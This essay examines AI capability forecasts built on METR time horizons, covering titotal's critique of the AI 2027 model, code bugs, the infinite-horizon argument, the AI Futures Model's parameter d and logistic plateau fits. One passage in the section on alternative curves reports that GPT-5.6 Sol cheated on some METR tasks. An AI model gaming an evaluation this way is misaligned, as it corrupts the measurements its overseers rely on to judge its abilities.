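### The starting horizon

In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published a critique of the model and its code. One objection was that the singularity date, D/(1 − r), does not depend on the starting horizon. Someone could start the curve from a nanosecond, set the requirement at a trillion years, and still get a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had made a similar change to the code, reducing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date stayed in mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

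The formula confirms the objection. Starting at 15 nanoseconds adds almost 36 doublings, which would take 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. Under the 10 per cent rule, the extra doublings delay Lifland's ten-year horizon by only eight months.

Lifland and his colleagues replied in late 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They accept the algebra but say the experiment should also lengthen the first doubling when it lowers the starting horizon. In their view, the length of a doubling depends on how capable AI systems already are, and earlier doublings take longer. If doubling a 15-minute horizon takes 4.5 months, doubling a 7.5-minute horizon should take 5 months. Lengthening the first doubling in this way moves the whole curve to the right. By this rule, going from a 15-nanosecond horizon to a 15-minute one would take about 160 years.

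Under this growth law, the singularity date is 1/(a·b·x₀^b), which depends on the starting value x₀ if the constant a stays fixed. titotal's experiment changes the starting horizon but keeps the first doubling time. This also changes a, so the experiment compares two different growth laws.

The objection still matters in practice, because the model takes the starting horizon and the first doubling time as separate inputs. Suppose METR's tasks were too easy and every measured horizon was twice as long as it should be. Correcting this would halve the starting horizon but leave the measured doubling time unchanged. It would delay Lifland's date by 4.5 months under constant doubling times but by less than one month under shrinking ones. The superexponential forecast therefore depends almost entirely on D and r rather than on the present level of ability.

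He also criticised the original model for using exactly 15 minutes in every simulation, even though METR's measurement has wide error bars. The forecasters thought some uncertainty in that value would be plausible but would have little effect on the result. For superexponential simulations, the small effect follows from the same arithmetic.

### Doublings that take weeks

Near the end of the curve, with the median inputs, the horizon rises from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. These are weeks of ordinary progress, since the model adds the speed-up from AI research separately. Computing power, data and staff change very little in five weeks, so in a later exchange titotal asked what would make a new system so much more reliable on tasks ten times longer.

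The simulations stop when the horizon reaches the required length, so a forecaster needs the curve only up to that point. But even at Lifland's median requirement of ten years, the next doubling takes about 25 days. At Jurkovic's shorter requirement, it takes about 48 days.

The forecasters' substantive answer is that long tasks draw mostly on the same general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that can do very long tasks needs little improvement to do longer ones. That would explain why each step is small, but not how companies could take one every few weeks when each new system needs design, training and testing. Ord raises this difficulty about feedback loops in general. If improvement came in larger, less frequent steps, the horizon could still follow the curve on average for a while, but not all the way to T.

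### The fit to earlier systems

A forecaster can also test a growth curve by extending it backwards and comparing it with past measurements. When titotal did this, the superexponential curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly and the exponential fitted somewhat better. He concluded that no empirical evidence justified giving the superexponential curve a probability of 40 per cent or more.

Most of the misfit came from a bug in how the code handled AI's help with research. The code multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by a multiplier that starts at about 1.1 and reaches 8.5 in Lifland's median estimate when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland meant the part of this multiplier above 1 to grow at a steady percentage rate, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 halfway. The code instead applied steady growth to the whole multiplier, which gives 3.06 halfway.

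The faulty version of the speedup falls below one when run backwards. titotal calculates that it was about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI tools had slowed research down. The superexponential curve already had long doubling times in the past, and this made them even longer, so the curve gave old systems time horizons that were too long.

The forecasters acknowledged the bug and reran the comparison. The superexponential curve then fitted much better, and the exponential fitted the earliest systems worse. A rough calculation that leaves out any research speed-up shows why. METR's data give GPT-3, from May 2020, an 80% horizon of about 2 seconds. Projecting back to that date from 15 minutes in February 2025 gives about 4 seconds under the 10 per cent rule, and about a seventh of a second with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

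The forecasters attributed much of the improved fit to luck, since they had not tested the curve against old data before publishing it. They also argued that such tests should carry limited weight, because METR's series joins three sets of tasks with different properties and they doubted that a two-second horizon for GPT-3 means much. If the old measurements are that weak, they can't count as evidence for the curve either. The forecasters accepted this, and said the apparent acceleration so far was little evidence for their curve compared with the conceptual arguments.

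The comparison also showed that the model's "exponential" simulations are not exponential in calendar time. The model applies the speed-up from AI research to all three growth patterns, so even when each doubling of the horizon takes the same number of months of ordinary progress, it takes less and less calendar time. The forecasters added a note that the labels describe growth before AI helps with research. The 45 or 50 per cent they gave to "exponential" growth is therefore the probability that the speed-up from AI research is the only source of acceleration, and neither forecaster gave much weight to a plain exponential in calendar time.

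### Measurements since publication

Later measurements do little to distinguish constant from shrinking doubling times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about one hour. Assuming a first doubling of 4.5 months and no speed-up from AI research, the horizon would reach about 8 hours by April 2026 with constant doubling times and about 10 hours with shrinking ones. METR estimated a horizon of 17.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview that month.

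Both forecasts are too low, though METR's interval for that system only just excludes the lower one. A constant doubling time of 3.3 months would also match the estimate, so the result suggests that the first doubling time was too long but does not show that doubling times are shrinking.

By December 2025 the forecasters had moved in the other direction, from 4.5 months to about 5.5 or 6. They noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon, 26 minutes in August 2025, implied a doubling time of about 7 months if they counted from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though this was not their main reason. Counted from 1 April, when the simulations start, it implies about 5 months. (*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives 4, because it counts the interval to 7 August as 3.2 months instead of 4.2.)

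### The published graph

Most people saw the curve in a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which the forecasters and others also shared on social media. The graph's caption said that each doubling gets 15 per cent easier, but the model used 10 per cent, and titotal found that the model's code did not produce the graph. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest systems, which would have made the fit look worse.

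Lifland confirmed that he had drawn a simplified curve, chosen to reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the scenario. He had used the higher percentage as a crude allowance for AI's help with research. He had meant to replace the curve with a simulation from the model but ran out of time.

The forecasters later found another error. The code made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15 per cent easier, when it should have done this for each doubling of the horizon itself. In the function they had plotted, the logarithm of the horizon is linear in

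y = e^(0.395·t^1.15)

where t is time. This stays finite at every date, so the published graph did not show a hyperbola at all. It resembles the double exponential that Kwa and colleagues had considered and set aside. Compared with simulations that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, it was at the edge of the range, with faster growth in 2025. The curve they had intended to draw was well within the range.

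The error mattered because people used the graph to judge new results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, posted that new measurements seemed consistent with its "controversial superexponential prediction", but said it was far too early to tell. In reply to titotal, the forecasters apologised for the bug and revised the graph to include simulations from the model, but they thought he had exaggerated the harm. The graph rose faster in 2025 than a typical simulation, so results that matched it were ahead of the model. A correct graph would have made those results look like stronger evidence for an early date.

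That defence is right about the direction of the evidence, but measurements that lie on one curve cannot confirm a curve with a different equation. The forecasters agree that they learned more from the results about the speed of growth than about its shape.

### Other curves through the same measurements

To show how much the choice of equation matters, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three free parameters. The first follows the shrinking-doubling rule, in which the first doubling takes 4.6 months and each later one takes 8.4 per cent less time than the one before. In the second, the logarithm of the horizon is a quadratic function of time, so the horizon grows faster and faster but stays finite. The two curves fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

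He then drew six curves, each with a story about why some of the data deserve more weight, and endorsed none of them. The table shows when each curve reaches the two forecasters' required horizons.

| Curve and story | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter; the oldest systems do not count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The model's 10% rule with its research speed-up and Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
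| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace, which is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadratic in the logarithm, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, with an arbitrary ceiling of 10 hours | Never | Never |

Later measurements conflict with some of these curves. The 80% horizons METR measured up to June 2026 were far below 1.5 months, unless it counted attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. The two fastest curves therefore look wrong, though correcting the research speed-up bug in the second would delay its dates. The logistic curve's ceiling also looks too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had 50% horizons above 10 hours. A logistic with a higher ceiling would still fit.

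The forecasters agreed with the demonstration and said it would have fit on their own blog. They also agreed that they had picked a simple function without spending much time comparing alternatives before publication. Titotal thought that people should not base decisions on a model with so little support for its main curve, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters replied that the alternative to a flawed model is unaided intuition, and that robust plans have to allow for an early date as well as a late one.

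Someone holding either position could still give the curve some probability. His table is a strong argument against presenting a date from any one of these curves as a result derived from the data. The original forecast spread its probability over three patterns, but it used 10 per cent as the ratio in every superexponential simulation, and that number was not based on METR's measurements.

### Changes to the growth assumption

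Lifland revised the model in May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, following suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision replaced the fixed ratio with a range, which moved the median date by only one month. It also changed when doubling times begin to shrink, which delayed the median by five months. In the original, they shrank from the first day of a superexponential simulation. In the revised version, that happens in a quarter of simulations, and in most of the others they start to shrink only after the horizon has reached a greater length.

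The point at which doubling times start to shrink has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose doublings take 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one month of work, after which each takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The horizon would reach Lifland's ten-year requirement in about 65 months, compared with 37 months if the shrinking starts immediately and 73 if it never starts.

Delaying the start of shrinking doubling times seemed odd to titotal. By his reading, about 90 per cent of simulations now eventually became superexponential, but the speed-up in METR's recent data could no longer support that assumption, because most simulations still treated growth as exponential at that point. The forecasters replied that the conceptual case for superexponential growth is stronger for long tasks than for short ones, though they were not sure that a delayed start was the right way to represent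 this. They later said that they should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than the original 45 per cent.

Lifland's median for the simpler method moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the May revision. Thirteen months of that delay came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, not from the growth curve. Correcting the bug in the research speed-up added nine months, which moved the median to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

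The forecast still depends heavily on the growth curve. Lifland wrote in June 2025 that someone who was very confident that doubling times do not shrink on their own should think a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 significantly less likely, but still above 10 per cent if they accepted the rest of the model.

The project's next model, released in December 2025, uses the same rule with a median ratio of 0.92. It measures progress in effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) instead of the original model's months of ordinary progress. If progress continued at a steady pace and the first doubling took 4.5 months, raising the ratio from 0.9 to 0.92 would delay the singularity from 45 months to 56.

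## The argument that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially

The AI 2027 forecasters base their shrinking doubling times on a conceptual argument that Kwa and colleagues also mention in a paragraph of their original paper. The argument has four steps.

1. AI systems will eventually do tasks of every length at least as well as skilled people do.
2. For such a system, no task is so long that people do better at it, so its time horizon is infinite.
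3. An exponential curve is finite at every date.
4. The time horizon therefore has to grow faster than exponentially at some point before AI systems reach the level in step 1.

In the comment on that paper where he proposed the 10 per cent rule, Kokotajlo imagined an AI system that can reliably do any task that takes a professional ten years, but not one that takes 160 years. On an exponential trend, the system would need four more doublings to close the gap, which might take another two years. He thought it far more likely that the system would jump to tasks of any length. One of the METR researchers largely agreed, but said the team had left a forecast of faster-than-exponential growth out of the paper because it would rest on guesswork, such as whether each doubling should take 10 or 20 per cent less time than the last.

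### Why longer tasks might need fewer new skills

Kokotajlo also offered a mechanism, which is that long tasks mostly use the same general skills as shorter ones. He expects each increase in task length to require fewer new skills than the last, because a person who can work alone for a day needs to learn little more to work alone for ten days. The forecasters later made a similar argument in their reply to titotal.

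Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving from 1-hour to 10-hour tasks takes 30 new skills, the next tenfold step takes 15, the one after that takes 5, and longer tasks need no further skills. If AI systems gain ten skills a year, the three steps take three years, a year and a half, and six months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after five years, even though the systems gain skills at a constant rate.

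Readers questioned the assumption that AI systems learn skills at a steady rate. Training data for very long tasks are scarce, and each attempt takes more computing power, so the last skills might also be the slowest to acquire. Another reader thought that skills improve gradually and can keep improving well past the human level, so a system never suddenly has them all. Kokotajlo agreed that skills improve gradually but didn't think this changed the argument much.

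The mechanism fits Kokotajlo's view of AI when work on the scenario began. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview, Lifland recalls Kokotajlo's sense that AI systems were already very good at most things except tasks with many steps. This version of the argument requires only that going from one year to ten years is easier than going from one hour to ten hours, not that the horizon becomes infinite. Future measurements could in principle test that claim.

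### Infinite compared with what?

Step 2 treats the horizon as a comparison between an AI system and people. Kokotajlo defines it this way in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced the successor to the AI 2027 timelines model. A system has a horizon of X if an employer should use it for coding tasks much shorter than X and hire a person for tasks much longer than X. Once the system is the better choice at every length, no finite X meets this definition.

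METR's horizon, by contrast, does not adjust for how often people succeed, and people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay that re-analyses METR's data, puts the 50% horizon of METR's own human participants at 98 minutes. The fitted curve gives them a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. A system that matched these participants at every task length would have a METR horizon of 98 minutes. METR thinks the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Better-motivated people would score higher, but their success rate would probably still fall with task length.

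The AI 2027 forecasters acknowledged this problem in their April 2025 forecast, writing that AI systems might never reach infinite horizons on METR's definition because METR grades absolute success. One of them later suggested that the obstacle was mostly faulty tasks, since longer tasks are more likely to contain an ambiguity or a bug that makes them unsolvable. He thought a sufficiently capable system would have an infinite horizon on a flawless set of tasks.

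A critic replied that no complex system is perfectly reliable. Suppose a system succeeds on 99 per cent of tasks that take a million years. If a ten-million-year task consists of ten of those in a row, the system has a 90 per cent chance of completing it. Its chance of completing 69 in a row is 50 per cent, so its time horizon is 69 million years, which is finite. The forecaster said this was his main reason for doubting a finite-time singularity, although he found it strange to think that even the most capable possible AI would almost always fail at tasks beyond some length.

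A LessWrong contributor reached a similar conclusion by asking why tasks take a long time. Some are hard, and a more able system may see a solution that a weaker one cannot. Others have many steps, and a system that makes random errors will eventually make one it cannot repair. If the chance of a fatal error is 0.1 per cent for each hour of human work in the task, the 50% horizon is 693 hours. Halving the rate of fatal errors doubles the horizon, so the horizon grows exponentially if that rate halves at regular intervals, and becomes infinite only if the rate reaches zero. METR's long tasks are both harder and longer than its short ones, so it is hard to tell from its data which limit matters more.

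### Finite horizons that already exceed people

A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that a finite system must always have a finite horizon, and that superhuman ability doesn't require an infinite one. A software engineer might work for 40 years and spend a quarter of that time writing software, or ten years of continuous work. An AI system that could complete ten-year tasks with 80 per cent reliability would then exceed what any one person could do. A horizon that grows exponentially eventually reaches ten years, and later a thousand, without its growth rate having to increase.

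METR times tasks using only successful attempts, which strengthens this point. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed, so it would be misleading to call the proof a seven-year task for mathematicians. Most tasks that take a successful person ten years are probably also ones that many skilled people would fail, so a system that did half of them would already be well ahead of people.

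Another commenter on the blog defended the infinite horizon. People can do some things in a few minutes that a field mouse could never do, so those tasks are infinitely long in mouse time. Likewise, AI systems may one day do things that no person could do in any amount of time. This use of the term is coherent, but METR can't place such a task on its scale because it needs a person to finish the task first.

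Even if the first three steps hold, they imply little about the forecast. They are consistent with an exponential that continues until the horizon reaches ten years and then jumps to infinity, and also with a curve that started bending in 2019. Chess shows how abrupt the jump can be. If someone had measured chess programs by how long a grandmaster needed to think to beat them, the measure would have risen steadily and then jumped to infinity shortly after Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, even though the programs' playing strength made no comparable jump.

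The argument is also not a reason to expect an automated coder sooner. Exponential growth can reach a one-month horizon, if that is enough. If only an infinite horizon is enough, the target is harder, and AI can reach it only if growth bends upward. Forecasting an early date requires independent evidence that the bend comes soon.

### Measuring AI against human reliability

Kokotajlo answered the physicist with a toy model. A person's performance on a problem rises in a straight line with the time spent on it, and so does an AI system's. The system starts higher, because it knows more, but its line is less steep. The horizon is the length at which the lines cross:

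crossing point = head start / (human slope − AI slope)

If the head start is 10 units and the gap between the slopes narrows from 1.0 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the lines cross at 10, 12.5, about 17, 25 and 50. One more equal step makes the slopes equal and the crossing point infinite. If the slope improves steadily, the crossing point therefore follows the simplest hyperbola, a constant divided by the time left until the slopes are equal. The physicist objected that performance levels off with time and has no natural unit, so rescaling the axis can change the shape of the lines. Kokotajlo agreed that straight lines were too simple, but said curved ones gave the same qualitative result.

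*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* applies the same idea to METR's data. It defines a system's horizon as the task length up to which the system succeeds more often than METR's human participants. In METR's success curve, with logarithms to base 2, the participants have a steepness of 0.38 and a 50% horizon of 98 minutes. If a system has steepness β and a 50% horizon of h minutes, the two success curves cross at a length H given by

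log₂ H = (β·log₂ h − 0.38·log₂ 98) / (β − 0.38)

GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and outperforms the participants on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours, the length at which both succeed roughly 36% of the time. Newer systems tend to have flatter curves, though the trend is noisy. When β falls to 0.38, the denominator is zero and the human-relative horizon is infinite, while METR's 50% horizon is still finite.

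By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizons of the same systems. The essay then compares an exponential with a hyperbola using Akaike weights, which score each curve's fit with a penalty for extra parameters and add up to one. The hyperbola gets 0.99 on the human-relative horizon, while the exponential is slightly ahead on METR's horizon, with 0.55. On the fitted hyperbola, AI would beat the participants at tasks of every length from September 2026. The essay leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and warns that the weights depend heavily on which systems the fit includes.

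The next measurement showed how fragile the method is. Claude Opus 4.5 has a steepness of 0.40, barely above the participants' 0.38, and the formula gives it a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or 3.7 million years of full-time work. With a steepness of 0.42 and the same 50% horizon, the result would have been about 8 million minutes. At such lengths the method compares two predicted success rates that are both close to zero.

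The human baseline matters just as much. If properly motivated participants would succeed on 50 per cent of 16-hour tasks instead of 22 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon drops from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, slightly below that of the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When a reader asked for evidence that Claude was already a superhuman coder, the author replied that he had not claimed this and that the result shows the need for better human data. The stronger baseline moves the fitted singularity by only four months, to December 2026, but a measure that can change by a factor of 12 billion when one assumption changes is poor evidence for the shape of a curve.

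The essay establishes that the infinite-horizon argument is sound when horizons are measured relative to people. But according to the essay, the argument is poorly supported for METR's fixed 50% and 80% horizons, which the AI Futures Project extrapolates.

### One parameter for the whole dispute

The AI Futures Model reduces the dispute to a single number, the doubling difficulty growth factor d, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last, measured in effective compute. If one doubling takes a tenfold increase in effective compute and d is 0.92, the next takes a 10^0.92-fold, or 8.3-fold, increase, and the one after that takes a 7.0-fold increase. If d is 1, every doubling takes the same increase, and if d is above 1, each takes a larger increase than the last. Any value below 1 gives an infinite horizon at a finite level of effective compute.

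The developers describe the calculation in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement. They convert METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute, then extend it with the chosen d until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. An automated coder is a system that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff, and the effective compute at that point becomes the requirement. The share of coding that AI can do follows a logistic curve that reaches 100 per cent at the requirement, and this automation speeds up research. METR's horizons and d enter the model only through the requirement.

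The next table isolates that step. It starts from an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, close to the best measured in late 2025, and uses Lifland's median estimate of 5.5 months for the first doubling. It also assumes that effective compute keeps growing at the same pace.

| Horizon required | Doublings | d = 0.85 | d = 0.92 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (167 hours) | 8.4 | 2.3 years | 2.9 years | 3.8 years |
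| 10 years | 15.3 | 2.8 years | 4.1 years | 7.0 years |
| 130 years | 19.0 | 2.9 years | 4.6 years | 8.7 years |

The model's default requirement is a time horizon of 130 years. Kwa told the developers that even three years seemed "complete overkill" for automating enough coding, and Kokotajlo sets the requirement below the default for the same reason.

Someone who rejects the infinite horizon will usually also accept a shorter finite one, which makes their forecast earlier and offsets some of the delay from switching to an exponential. In the table, an exponential reaches a one-month requirement before a superexponential reaches a 130-year requirement. Kokotajlo acknowledges that switching to an exponential changes what a horizon means and so might change the length an automated coder needs. He told the physicist that an exponential with a lower requirement was a reasonable view. Comparisons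 that change only d therefore overstate how far apart two consistent forecasters would be.

### How far d moves the forecast

The choice of d matters even more in the full model than in the table. A LessWrong contributor changed only this setting in the public version and recorded the date it forecast for superintelligence, which the project defines as AI far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. The third row comes from Kokotajlo's own test.

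| Other settings | Milestone | d below 1 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Superintelligence | July 2034 (d = 0.92) | After 2045 |
| Hand-picked for an early date | Superintelligence | December 2027 (d = 0.85) | November 2034 |
| Kokotajlo's | Automated coder | 2029 | 2034 |

The change is larger than in the simplified calculation because growth in computing power and research staff slows down in the model, so any extra doublings fall in years when each one takes longer. With the default settings, a d of 0.99 already puts the automated coder in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044, and with d at 1 another user got a forecast of 2042 for the automated coder.

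When the automated coder arrives later, superintelligence apparently takes longer to follow, whatever causes the delay, because computing power is growing more slowly by then. Kwa noticed that the gap between the two was 2.7 years with d at 0.90 and more than four years with d at 1. As a test, one of the developers left d unchanged and instead lengthened the present doubling time to 9.5 months. The automated coder arrived in December 2039 and superintelligence in February 2044, almost the same dates as with d at 0.99.

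In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa reports that the parameter d alone can move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate d, and his own model leaves d out.

Kokotajlo's test also shows that a short present doubling time can make up for a lack of superexponential growth. With exponential growth and a doubling time of about four months, matching the faster recent trend, he forecasts an automated coder in 2030, only a year later than with his preferred superexponential. A forecaster who thinks the acceleration of 2024 is permanent therefore relies much less on superexponential growth for an early date than one who expects a return to the older trend.

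### What supports a value below 1

The AI Futures Project sets d below 1 mainly because of the infinite-horizon argument. Kokotajlo adds that a forecaster who expects a sudden jump rather than a smooth curve should still be unsure when the jump will come. The probability that it has happened then rises gradually over time, so a smooth superexponential is a reasonable approximation. Lifland would set d lower if he did not expect a shortage of very long training tasks to make later doublings harder.

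Neither of them relies much on the recent speed-up in METR's data. Kokotajlo considered reading it as superexponential growth already under way, but decided against it because other benchmarks sped up at the same time, which the infinite-horizon argument doesn't explain. A one-time boost from reinforcement learning would explain both speed-ups. He still thought it possible, though not likely, that this was the speed-up the argument predicts a year or two before horizons become infinite.

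METR took a similar position in its January 2026 note on the limits of the time horizon measure. It accepts that there is a "good argument" for eventual superexponential growth, but says that it has little data on how steep that growth will be, and that changing d can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder between 2028 and 2050. METR also questions what a very long horizon means, because all of its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none. METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two, and reasonable people could extend the trend to quite different values.

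The strongest claim that time horizons are already growing faster than exponentially comes from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The claim covers only software tasks that need no new ideas and whose results are easy to check. On these, the essay estimates that the best public systems had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years by March 2026. That is about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, rather than the four times the essay's author had expected.

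The proposed cause is error recovery. On such a task, an AI system can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix what fails, and repeat. A bad decision then delays the project but seldom ruins it. As recovery gets better, the length of a task matters less, and each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last. This answers the LessWrong contributor's objection, since only mistakes that the system never repairs limit its horizon.

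The author gave AI systems two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. The systems completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code quality was low and they needed occasional reminders to keep going. On a difficult AI research task, where progress depended on choosing good ideas, they completed between a few days and a little over a week of work.

These results are good evidence that horizons differ enormously between kinds of task, but weaker evidence about the growth curve. The estimate spans more than a factor of ten, and data from a single date cannot show whether doubling times are shrinking. A large gap between checkable tasks and METR's tasks could also come from a one-time gain when systems learned to test their own work. The essay estimates a much lower 90% horizon on the same tasks and expects it to be only hours or days at the end of 2026,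 so the systems still fail on many long tasks in ways that repeated testing doesn't fix.

### The 2026 updates

The forecasters have since shortened their timelines and reduced their reliance on d. By AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) replaced the time horizon as the model's main guide to the automated coder. They said that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would do, and that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. The old method remains an option with a smaller weight, alongside one that uses AI companies' revenue.

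Most of the weight now goes to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028.

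With so few doublings left, the choice of curve has little effect on the date. If each doubling took 8 per cent less time than the last, the automated coder would arrive less than three months earlier, compared with about four years earlier for a 130-year horizon in the table above. The date depends instead on the present level of uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. That figure comes from a METR study that probably underestimates the effect, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With his other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 puts the automated coder in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 puts it in autumn 2027.

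The full model still uses the infinite-horizon argument, but applies it to the share of coding tasks that AI can do. That share follows a logistic curve with a default ceiling of 105 per cent. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead chose a ceiling above 100 because a ceiling of exactly 100 would leave some tasks that people always do better, which they consider unrealistic. As AI approaches the automated coder, the higher ceiling makes uplift grow faster than exponentially. Kwa calls the 105 per cent somewhat arbitrary.

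## Logistic curves and forecasts of a plateau

The AI Futures Model could set the ceiling of its automation curve at 105 per cent because the share of a company's coding that can be automated has a known maximum of 100 per cent. Kwa's simpler timelines model also applies its logistic curve to a share of work. A time horizon has no such maximum, so a forecaster who expects horizons to level off has to estimate the ceiling from the measurements. Measurements from before the inflection point contain almost no information about the ceiling.

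### Two ceilings ten times apart

Suppose a horizon starts at one hour and follows one of two logistic curves. The first has a ceiling of 100 hours, and the horizon doubles every 4.0 months while it is far below that. The second has a ceiling of 1,000 hours and an early doubling time of 4.2 months.

| Month | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
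| 8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| 24 | 39 | 50 |
| 32 | 72 | 164 |
| 40 | 91 | 424 |
| 48 | 98 | 734 |

Over the first 16 months, the curves are never more than about 4 per cent apart. A lower ceiling slows growth a little from the start, and a slightly longer doubling time has nearly the same effect, so a fit can substitute one for the other. METR's measurements have errors of about a factor of two in each direction, and the curves do not differ by that much until about month 30, four months after the lower curve passes its inflection point.

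Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem by splitting the growth law into two parts:

dy/dt = k·H(y)·y

Here k is the early growth rate and H is a damping term that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches its ceiling L. For a logistic curve, H = 1 − y/L. Early measurements determine k well but provide little information about H, because H is close to 1 whenever L is much larger than y.

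The ceiling can be even harder to estimate with other S-shaped curves. If H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling and only then starts to fall, growth is exponential up to that point, and even infinitely many perfect measurements from that period could not reveal the ceiling. A shortage of chips or electricity might act like this, since it has little effect until demand reaches supply.

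In a simulation, Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. These averages overstate the method's accuracy, because before seeing any data they assumed that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range centered on the true value.

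*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reaches a similar result for population growth, where measurements from only the early and middle parts of the curve leave an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling. According to the handbook *Forecasting: theory and practice* (2020), some practitioners think no estimate of the ceiling can be trusted before the curve reaches its midpoint.

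### Why fits place the plateau near the present

A logistic fit to early data is biased as well as uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues found that it tends to put the inflection point close to the date of the last measurement. The inflection point is at half the ceiling, so the estimated ceiling is about twice the current level. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection date moved forward with the forecast date until the real inflection, around day 20. With this bias, a forecaster who had only the first 16 months of data in the table above would expect a ceiling of about 28 hours.

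Sandberg and colleagues also collected real cases. A paper from July 2020 fitted a logistic curve to COVID-19 infections and forecast a peak that October and 14 million total cases. By the time they wrote, the count was at least ten times that total. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters have announced an imminent peak ever since, while production has kept rising.

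They advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that the damping sets in early and weakens later. Independent knowledge of the ceiling helps much more. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, so the curve has a known upper limit before anyone counts cases. Another rule of thumb is that forecasts become reliable once the quantity passes a third of its ceiling, but a forecaster has to know the ceiling to apply it.

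### A plateau dated to June 2025

The most prominent logistic forecast for AI appeared in February 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning later accepted a version as a position paper. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), by a team from the Wharton School, disputes METR's exponential even as a short-term forecast. METR had said that a logistic fit to its data puts the inflection point far in the future, but the Wharton team's logistic fit to the time horizons of 15 frontier models put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before the forecast appeared.

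They also reported that the logistic curve fits much better, with a mean squared error of 27.37 squared minutes against 339.93 for METR's exponential. The square roots give typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

The paper's case against the exponential depends on comparing errors in minutes, but METR's line minimises errors in logarithms. The same mismatch produced the false hyperbola of 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it. A logistic curve has three parameters and an exponential two, so some improvement in fit was certain whatever the true trend.

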